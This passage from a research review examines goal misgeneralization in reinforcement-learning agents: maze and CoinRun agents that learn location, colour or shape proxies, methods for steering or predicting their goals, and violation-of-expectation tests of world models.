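The 2% in the first row also accounts for little reward. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, the agent missed the moved coin in about 41% of levels. If a similar agent had trained with moved coins in 2% of its levels, it would have lost at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the possible return by ignoring them. In the corner maze, agents still went to the corner when 1% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere, though they could lose up to 1% of the return by doing so. The comparison is rough because the games and training runs differ, but it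 suggests that the lost return alone doesn't determine which goal an agent learns.

The corner shortcut also took about ten times as many corrective levels to fix as the dish shortcut. A shortcut based on a place may be harder to correct than one based on a second object, but this comparison covers only one pair of mazes, and collecting keys was as hard to correct as going to the corner.

Moving the reward around within a small area helps less in the maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a top-right region, which they widened from 1 square to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they relied on location until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues later examined 15 of these networks. The two trained with regions one or two squares wide never pursued cheese outside the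 top-right five-by-five area. In the other 13, cheese farther from the corner was less likely to attract the agent, even when the training region had been 15 squares wide.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of a maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents that had trained with more misplaced cheese succeeded at a larger share of these positions, so the goal an agent learns can apply to only part of a maze.

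They also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep choosing those levels. They prove that if an agent is trained to minimize its worst-case regret, and training ends within ε of the best achievable worst case, the agent loses at most ε under any mix of the available levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary training failed at that percentage.

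The theorem assumes that the program can find the worst levels, which in practice requires an estimate of the best possible return. One method used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated the regret in those levels and the program often skipped them. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in that game.

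*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained to avoid lava and reach a goal in one fixed layout. Its policy was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the squares around the agent, and inspecting the tree showed that it solved that layout without capturing the task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, so it no longer acted competently, besides failing to reach the reward. Training on randomised layouts produced a tree that solved them.

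Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent no rewards in the new levels. Their proprietary method compared images from 50 levels with moved coins against the rewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the coin by choosing between two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

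### A signal for the cheese

Mini and colleagues' network with 11 cheese-tracking channels was trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. This may explain why it represented the cheese's location much more clearly than the CoinRun agent represented the coin's. The CoinRun agent could collect every reward in training without tracking the coin. The maze agent could get near the cheese by heading for the corner, but for the last few steps it had to distinguish which of up to 25 squares held the cheese.

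To measure how well editing these channels redirects the agent, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze and targeted one square at a time. They then calculated how strongly the edited policy favoured the shortest path to that square. If the path has n moves and the policy gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

```
path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
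```

On 13 × 13 mazes, editing a single channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These scores are per move, so an agent with a 0.695 probability of making the correct move each time would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-move path without a mistake, though it might still arrive after a detour.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must also carry information about the cheese outside the 11 channels. The channels also carry some information about other things. Swapping in values from another maze with its cheese in the same place changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 0.88% on average. The change was 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place, a modest difference in the expected direction. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random changed the probabilities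 by about 0.6%.

The farther a square was from the path between the start and the top-right corner, the harder it was to send the agent there. The edits seem to have competed with the agent's tendency to head for the corner. If they had changed the target square given to a general route-finder, they should have worked about equally well everywhere.

### Cheese and corner in one policy

The network never had to choose between the two goals in training. An agent that headed for the top right and turned towards the cheese when close to it would have collected every reward. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the same agent should turn towards the cheese if it passes nearby and otherwise continue to the corner.

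Mini and colleagues' results largely fit this picture. They studied 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances together predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was less likely to choose the cheese as any of these distances increased.

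The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helps predict the agent's choice, although an efficient route-planner would count only the steps, since walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese close by activates the agent's pursuit of it. They are more cautious about whether the straight-line distance itself causes the choice, because it is closely related to the walking distance, and leaving out either measure from the fork barely reduced the accuracy of the predictions.

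Further edits suggest that the cheese and the corner influence the policy separately. The researchers subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. The researchers also built a "corner vector" from a pair of mazes, one of which had a path reaching farther into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which would not happen if a single internal variable controlled the balance between cheese and corner.

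The researchers moved the cheese but did not repaint it or replace it with something similar. The experiments therefore separate the cheese from its usual place but not from its appearance, and the cheese signal might be a response to cheese or to a patch of the right colour.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger's *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* describes agents in another simple environment that also pursued a mixture of possible goals. The researchers suspected that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, but often could not explain its choice.

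### Reading and redirecting other agents

Since 2025, researchers have found more detailed plans inside some agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Unlike the CoinRun and maze agents, this network has memory. Simple probes of the network's activity could predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction.

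Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan by editing the network's activity. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the activity at selected squares to make the agent take the long one. This worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56.2% to 80.6% when they were for a box. Comparable edits from untrained probes worked in at most about a third of cases on average. The agent still solved the puzzle in the successful cases, so these edits changed its route but not its final goal.

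Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* how a Sokoban network builds such plans. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values at obstacles cut off paths that cannot work. The plans start from wherever the boxes and targets are, and the network would not need those positions if it only had a fixed habit of going to one corner.

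An agent can also head for a region that its network represents as similar to its goal, instead of the goal itself. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examines agents that receive a goal state as part of their input. When the researchers started an agent closer to its goal, it went to the nearest such region, even if a shorter path led to the goal. This learned similarity need not match any feature that a person would pick out in the image.

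Mini and colleagues chose their edits by hand, while *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a method that learns them. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, edits the internal activity of the robot team's existing policy, which stays unchanged. The second policy can adjust its edits as the robots and their surroundings move.

Language models can receive a goal in words, so they need not learn to head for the corner where the goal sat during training. Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated the text mazes they gave their language model, and also swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on its performance. A probe of the model's activity could locate the goal to within two squares on average, even in a 15 × 15 maze. But replacing one layer's activity at the positions where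 the researchers had read this information did not redirect the model. Its moves changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers can also read a coding model's next sub-goal several tokens before the model starts to carry it out.

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, had more success with a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. In one scene, the robot was told to pick up the bowl on the stove, and a second bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. They left the instruction unchanged but replaced the model's internal features for the word "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". The robot then completed the task with the bowl on the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs, while random replacement features never had this effect. In the opposite direction,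 the same procedure worked in only 8 of 20 runs, but replacing more features raised that to 20.

Replacing the model's activity at a word for an object's location could change the goal as late as layer 6 of the model's 18 layers, numbered from 0. Replacing it at a word for the object itself worked only up to layer 2. When the researchers also replaced the activity for the rest of the instruction and for the camera images, they could change either kind of goal as late as layer 13. By the middle layers, the positions that process the images therefore seem to carry part of the goal. The two kinds of edit came from different sets of tasks, so the difference between places and objects may not fully explain the gap between layers 2 and 6.

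Perales Valdes and Garg had to choose scenes in which the robot depended on its instruction. The unedited policy succeeded without any instruction in 61 of 100 episodes across the ten tasks that included the two bowls.

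## Goals attached to colour or shape

An agent that cannot rely on a fixed place can still find the reward by its colour, shape or both. Three studies of maze agents have tested which of these the goal attaches to, with conflicting results. In the first, agents followed colour. The second traced that preference largely to the way computers store colour. In the third, shape usually mattered more.

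### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result with the original code, they noticed that the agent often could not see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a maze of 25 × 25 squares, that leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that survived covered only one to four pixels, which conveys little about their shape. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades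 of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with no dead ends and with new objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determined both the network's initial weights and the training mazes, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. Poor visibility weakens the original evidence, but it doesn't account for the result.

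### What the agent sees as yellow

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem. These agents would seem to follow colour if judged only by the first test, and shape if judged only by the second.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives an image. It gets three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grid. On a black background, the objects look like this:

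| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If it relies on the green channel, it cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If it relies on the red channel, it cannot see a green line.

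To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker match than the researchers had expected.

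The green channel alone cannot explain the agents' choices. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in that channel, so an agent that responded only to this brightness should be indifferent between them. Agents that chose the green line must also have responded to its shape, or to something correlated with shape, such as the number of bright pixels. The channel may determine which objects an agent can see, while shape helps determine which of those it approaches.

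Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. A yellow line looks the same as a red line in that channel, so the researchers expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem instead, and the researchers don't explain why. They do note that agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls. The green in a yellow line might have led some agents to avoid it too.

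Animal researchers have had a similar problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recounts an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Unlike the rats, the maze agents did use their visual input, but many of them picked up the cue that the experimenters called "yellow" in only one colour channel.

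### What the random seed changes

The 100 agents in each batch differed only in their seeds, so the seed alone could change whether an agent chose the gem or the line. To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Two others had no preference for the white line over a yellow one, as though they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue.

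The largest preferences are unlikely to be sampling noise because each comes from 1,000 mazes, although a search through that many measurements will always find some oddities. A researcher who trains only one agent could get an unusual one and would have no way of knowing.

Image classifiers' preference for shape over colour also varies with the seed. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a test from research on how children learn words. They showed a network an object and two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and checked which of the two was closer to the first in the network's internal features. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, chose the shape match 68% of the time on psychologists' test images and 97% of the time on pictures from the web. Networks with the same design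 and nearly the same accuracy differed greatly in how strongly they favoured shape, and the preference also fluctuated within a single training run.

Other preferences hardly depend on the seed. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly. They trained three kinds of network on these images, ten times each, and tested them on images where the cues disagreed. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue, and the order of preference was largely stable across seeds. The seed may matter most when two cues are about equally easy to learn, as the red and green channels are for a yellow line.

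### Twelve training objects and 276 choices

Brown and Young varied the training goal much more widely. Their objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and they trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals, which gave another 96 agents and 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, in 8 × 8 mazes with the goal in a random place.

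For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes with every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this system, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. That figure covers 298 agents, including 190 trained with an unrewarded object in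 the maze.

Averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature showed how much that feature influenced an agent's preferences. Among the 12 agents with a single training goal, shape generally had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest.

Early preferences also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it only a weak preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.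 Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

### Why the studies disagree

No experiment has tested the differences between the three studies separately, so any explanation of why their results differ is partly conjecture. The best supported explanation is that the first two studies used only one pair of shapes. Brown and Young found that an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. If they had trained only on red diamonds, they might have reported that goals attach to colour.

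Visibility probably contributed too. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, enough to draw a recognisable ring or cross, whereas the largest mazes in the original experiment had squares only two or three pixels wide. But the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze were about 12 pixels wide, and most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. The networks and the length of training also differed. Langosco and colleagues trained for 200 million steps, while Brown and Young trained for 3 million per stage.

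Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. They cite Ritter and colleagues and Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). This support is weaker than it looks, because the networks in both papers had learned from labels that depended wholly or largely on shape. Before any training, Feinman and Lake's convolutional network matched new objects by colour 42% of the time and by shape 38%. After learning eight categories defined by shape, from six examples of each, it matched by shape 75% of the time. Networks that learned categories defined by colour came to prefer colour, and needed fewer examples to do so. By contrast, Brown and Young's agents started with random weights, and colour identified their goal as reliably as shape did.

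Later studies of image classifiers also suggest that training matters more than architecture. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues built convolutional networks that did about equally well on normal images but very differently on negatives, which keep the shapes but change the colours. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that how much networks rely on shape, colour and texture varies by domain.

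There are also theories about which cue a network learns when several work equally well. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn cues with short descriptions, because far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) presents evidence that networks first learn the features that account for the most variation in the raw images, often colour or background. Black objects among black walls presumably add little variation, which fits their weak influence on the agents. Neither theory obviously explains why a cross should matter more than the colour red.

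### Predicting a goal from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals, without looking at the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates training on those. The ten numbers, w, are the latent variables. There are as many of them as there are features in the tests, four colours and six shapes. A ten-by-ten table S converts them into a value u for each feature, and an object's score v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape:

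```
u = S·w
v = u_colour + u_shape
p = e^v / (1 + e^v)
```

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches an object when that object is the only one in the maze. An object with a score of 0 then has an even chance of being reached. When there are two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

Simulated training then adjusts w, in small steps, to increase an objective J for the current goal:

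```
J = p + τ·h(p),   where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)
```

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second contains the entropy h(p), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Entropy is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term keeps the goal's score from rising forever. It makes the slope of J with respect to p equal to 1 − τv, so training stops when the score reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, which gives a final score of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

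What matters for new objects is how the colour and the shape share this rise in score. The sharing depends on a table K, which is S multiplied by its own transpose and measures how much training on one feature changes the value of another. If training runs until the score stops changing, each feature i ends up with this value:

```
new u_i = old u_i + (1/τ − v_goal) × K(i, goal) / K(goal, goal)
```

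K(i, goal) is the entry for feature i and the goal's colour plus the entry for feature i and the goal's shape. K(goal, goal) is the sum of K(i, goal) over the goal's two features. If the maze also contains an unrewarded object, the steps have an extra term that pushes against that object's features, and this formula no longer holds.

The method uses the same S, τ and starting value of −0.372 for every latent variable in every agent. Brown and Young fitted these values, 57 numbers in all, to match the behaviour of the 298 agents as closely as possible.

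### A red diamond, then a red cross

The fitted numbers make it possible to work through the case in which red blocks the cross. These are the entries of K for the three features involved:

| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | 0.352 | −0.414 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | 3.500 | −0.792 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.792 | 8.882 |

Before training, red has a value of −1.11, diamond −0.65 and cross −0.27. The red diamond therefore starts with a score of −1.76 and has to rise by 3.19 to reach 1.43. This rise is split between red and diamond in proportion to K(i, goal), which is 4.516 + 0.352 = 4.868 for red and 0.352 + 3.500 = 3.852 for diamond, a total of 8.720. Red gains 3.19 × 4.868 / 8.720 = 1.78, and diamond gains 1.41. Cross loses 0.44 because its entries with red and diamond are both negative.

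The second stage trains on the red cross. Red now has a value of 0.67 and cross has a value of −0.71, so the red cross starts at −0.04 and needs to rise by only 1.47, compared with 2.82 for an untrained agent. Red's value rises by 0.48 and cross's by 0.99.

| Feature | Before training | After the red diamond | After the red diamond, then the red cross | After the red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
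| Red | −1.11 | 0.67 | 1.15 | −0.19 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.71 | 0.28 | 1.63 |

Both training histories give the red cross a final score of 1.43, but the score comes from different features. The agent trained in two stages gets most of it from red and still values diamonds at 0.71. The agent trained only on the red cross gets all of it from the shape.

The difference shows up when neither training goal is present. For a maze containing a blue cross and a red plus, the method uses the remaining fitted values to predict that the agent trained only on the red cross will reach the blue cross first in 57% of episodes and the red plus first in 12%. For the agent that trained on the red diamond first, it predicts 11% for the blue cross and 63% for the red plus.

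The method gets the blocking right, but after the first stage, in which the agent trains on the red diamond, it gives red and diamond similar values, whereas the real agent strongly preferred red.

To measure how well the method does overall, Brown and Young used a loss that is zero when the predicted probabilities match the agent's behaviour exactly:

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
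| Simulated training on the last goal only | 0.204 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best feature values, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| Best object scores, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The loss was barely higher, at 0.153, for agents with held-out training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted agents with two, with a loss of 0.185 against 0.378 for equal guesses. The full method picked the object that the agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% excluding episodes that ended with neither object.

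The order of training mattered less than the individual cases suggest. A version trained on both goals at once had a loss of 0.153 on the full data, almost as low as the version trained on them in order.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent with a single seed. The averages over many agents probably don't depend much on any one seed, but the behaviour of the red-diamond agent might.

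### The whole object or the sum of its features

The method assumes that the value of a red cross to the agent is the value of red plus the value of a cross. Psychologists have long made the same assumption about animals. As *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains, the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning treats the strength of a compound stimulus as the sum of the strengths of its parts. An agent could instead value the combination itself, so that a red cross is worth more to it than the colour and shape added together.

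Four objects are enough to test this. Let V be the score of an object and compute:

```
D = V(red cross) − V(red plus) − V(blue cross) + V(blue plus)
```

If an object's score is the sum of its colour and shape values, each feature appears in D once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so D is zero. If the agent also gives the red cross a bonus as a whole object, D equals the bonus. A small but nonzero D could still come from the way the experimenter converts choices into scores. A reversal would be more convincing, such as an agent preferring a red cross to a blue cross but a blue plus to a red plus. If scores were sums, red would have to be worth both more and less than blue, which is impossible.

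Brown and Young do not report this comparison, but the last two rows of their results bear on it. Separate scores for whole objects fit the agents' choices better than sums of feature values do, with a loss of 0.092 against 0.125. Sums still achieve about 88% of the improvement over equal guesses. The object scores have an advantage because they use 24 numbers per agent instead of ten, and both versions could fit chance variation in the choices. But each agent supplied 27,600 episodes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and an object's value does not seem to be exactly the sum of its feature values.

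That doesn't mean the agents valued whole objects. A black cross may be hard to make out against black walls, in which case the cross shape would add less to a black object than to a red one. The sum would then fail because of the agent's perception rather than its goals. The bonus would be evidence of a goal attached to the whole object only if it belonged to the object the agent trained on and appeared whichever colours and shapes the experimenter compared that object with.

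Brown and Young also tried a version of their method with extra terms for pairs of features. Its loss was 0.161, compared with 0.177 for a similar version without those terms. The main method did better than both. It has no pair terms, but training on one feature can change the value of others. Brown and Young did not test a version with both, so it is unknown whether pair terms would improve the main method.

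Experiments on animals suggest a more demanding test, called a biconditional discrimination. As *SSCC TD* describes it, four stimuli form four pairs, and only two of the pairs bring a reward. In a maze, the designer could reward red crosses and blue pluses but not red pluses or blue crosses, so that each colour and each shape earns a reward equally often. An agent that adds up feature values cannot prefer both rewarded objects to both unrewarded ones, because the two sets have the same total value. People and animals can solve problems that adding feature values cannot solve, and *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* extends this to flies and smells. An agent that succeeded would show that it can value a combination of features when the reward requires it. D is the better test of whether it also does so after ordinary training on red crosses.

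Even a clear bonus for red crosses would not tie the goal to a persistent object, because any other red cross would earn the same bonus.

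## Surprise at impossible events

An agent whose goal attaches to one persistent object must at least distinguish an object that moves from one that vanishes while a similar one appears elsewhere. Psychologists test whether infants make this distinction using a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant an impossible event and a possible one as similar to it as they can make it, then compare the infant's responses. Researchers now use the same method on world models and on models that predict or generate video.

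### The drawbridge experiment

The best-known early example is an experiment on five-month-olds by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985). A screen lay flat on a table and swung up and over through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had habituated to this movement, the experimenters put a box behind the screen, in its path, where the screen hid it while rising. The screen then either stopped where it would have met the box, which was the possible event, or swung through the full 180 degrees, which was the impossible one. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, apparently because they represented the hidden box and expected it to block the screen.

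Novelty does not easily explain why the infants looked longer at the full swing. Infants do look longer at new things, but they had already grown tired of the full swing, so novelty should have drawn them to the shorter one. However, infants who have not finished habituating may prefer a familiar event, and a longer swing may hold their attention because it contains more movement. In a control experiment with the box out of the screen's path, the full swing was just as familiar and just as long, but the infants did not look at it longer. Some later experiments did find a preference for the full swing with no box in the way, and psychologists still disagree about this particular result.

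### From looking time to prediction error

A model has no gaze to measure, but an experimenter can compare its predictions with what happens next. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, use the standard score for a matched pair of clips:

```
S = E_impossible − E_possible
```

E is the model's prediction error on a clip, usually averaged over its frames, and "surprise" is a name for this error. A positive S counts as a correct answer, and the model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, with 50% expected by chance.

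Suppose a model predicts the pixels of the next frame as a red dot of ten pixels crosses a black background. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value of 0 or 1, and E is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose also that the model predicts the possible clip perfectly, so E_possible is 0. In one impossible clip, the dot jumps to another part of the screen. Ten pixels predicted to be red are black and ten predicted to be black are red, so S is 20. In another impossible clip, the dot stays on course but turns blue. In each of its ten pixels, the predicted red value is too high and the predicted blue value is too low, so S is again 20.

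Many recent world models predict an internal summary of the next frame instead of its pixels. The summary is a list of numbers, z, and the error is the squared distance between the predicted list and the one the model computes from the real frame:

```
E = ‖z_predicted − z_actual‖²
```

A change to the dot causes an error only if z encodes the property that changed. If z held only the dot's coordinates, for example, turning the dot blue would cause no error. Comparing the errors from teleporting and recolouring an object therefore gives some idea of how much position and colour matter to the model.

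### A teleported object and a recoloured one

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compares teleporting an object, which breaks the continuity of its path, with changing its colour, which leaves the path intact. The comparison uses a small world model trained on recorded observations and actions, without rewards. The model summarises each frame in 192 numbers and predicts the next summary from recent ones and the agent's action.

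LeWorldModel was tested in three simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. In PushT, a dot pushes a T-shaped block, and in Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it somewhere else. The tests compared an ordinary run of each task with one in which an object abruptly changed colour and one in which something jumped to a random position. The jumps raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three tasks (p < 0.01). Colour changes raised it less, and not significantly.

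Two other world models responded differently. PLDM learns from the same kind of recordings with a more complicated training objective, and DINO-WM makes its predictions from the features of an image network that had already learned from about 124 million pictures. This table shows which changes clearly raised each model's surprise:

| Model | TwoRoom | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | teleport only | teleport only | teleport only |
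| PLDM | both | both | neither consistently |
| DINO-WM | both | both | neither |

So world models in general are not indifferent to colour. The PushT comparison also favours the teleport, because both the dot and the block jumped but only the block changed colour.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, repeated the test with 100 matched events per task. They compared LeWorldModel with their own version of it, Fork-JEPA, which learns from an extra kind of data. They return the simulator to an earlier state, run two different actions from there, and train the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. They also train it to work out the previous state from the next one. These are the average prediction errors:

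| Task | Model | Before the event | Colour change | Teleport | Teleport ÷ colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.0686 | 1.5533 | 2.0644 | 1.3 |
| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.0072 | 0.4280 | 3.1959 | 7.5 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 0.0096 | 0.7724 | 1.9399 | 2.5 |
| PushT | Fork-JEPA | 0.0086 | 0.5817 | 1.9985 | 3.4 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.0043 | 0.5981 | 1.1242 | 1.9 |
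| Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.0029 | 0.2887 | 0.8693 | 3.0 |

Each model has its own scale of error, so only the ratios can be compared between models. Teleports caused more surprise than colour changes in every row, and the ratio was always higher for Fork-JEPA. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts the effects of actions well is better at distinguishing impossible motion from a change of appearance. The largest improvement was in TwoRoom, where Fork-JEPA also predicts those effects best.

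Colour changes still raised the error to between 23 and 139 times its normal level. This is hard to reconcile with the non-significant result that Maes and colleagues report for LeWorldModel. The tests differ in some details, including that Wu and colleagues recoloured the goal region in PushT rather than the block, and used the five steps before the event as their baseline rather than a separate ordinary run. But the colour change also had a large effect in TwoRoom and Cube, so the choice of object in PushT can't fully explain the discrepancy.

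The ratios also depend on how far the object jumps and how different the new colour is. A jump of a few pixels might cause less surprise than a change from red to blue. A more informative test would vary both and find the jump length that causes as much surprise as a given colour change. The existing results indicate that a jump to a random position disturbs these models' predictions more than the particular colour changes the researchers chose.

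### Where the surprise comes from

The usual score adds up errors from the whole clip, so a model can get a pair right for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai checked for this by marking the frames and image patches where the impossible event visibly differs from the possible one, and scoring the model only there. They tested V-JEPA models, which learn from video by predicting internal summaries of its missing parts.

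In one pair, the score was +0.0691 in the marked region but −0.0169 over the whole clip, so the usual method counted a correct local response as a failure. In another, the score was −0.0318 in the marked region and +0.0007 overall, so the model passed because of errors somewhere else. For one model, part-way through training on videos from cameras worn by young children, they compared the two methods on 150 pairs:

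| | Correct over the whole clip | Wrong over the whole clip |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in the marked region** | 47 | 24 |
| **Wrong in the marked region** | 19 | 60 |

The methods disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. The model's accuracy was 44% by the usual method and 47% by the local one, so neither result is evidence that it had learned the physics by that stage. Agreement rose to about 89% by the end of training, but it had also been about 89% before training began, so agreement doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

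Local scoring can also change the conclusion about a model that seems to do well. A V-JEPA model trained on recordings from three children got about 80% of the continuity pairs right by the usual method but 54% by the local one. A much larger model trained on about two million videos scored higher by the local method, at 73% compared with 68%.

One of Xu and Cai's examples points to a problem for tests with vanishing objects. Three models made larger errors on the possible event, even in the marked region. Xu and Cai suspect that this was because only the possible clip contained a moving object there. An empty background is easy to predict, so a model may show less "surprise" when an object disappears than when it keeps moving normally. The drawbridge experiment faced a similar objection, since its impossible event contained more movement.

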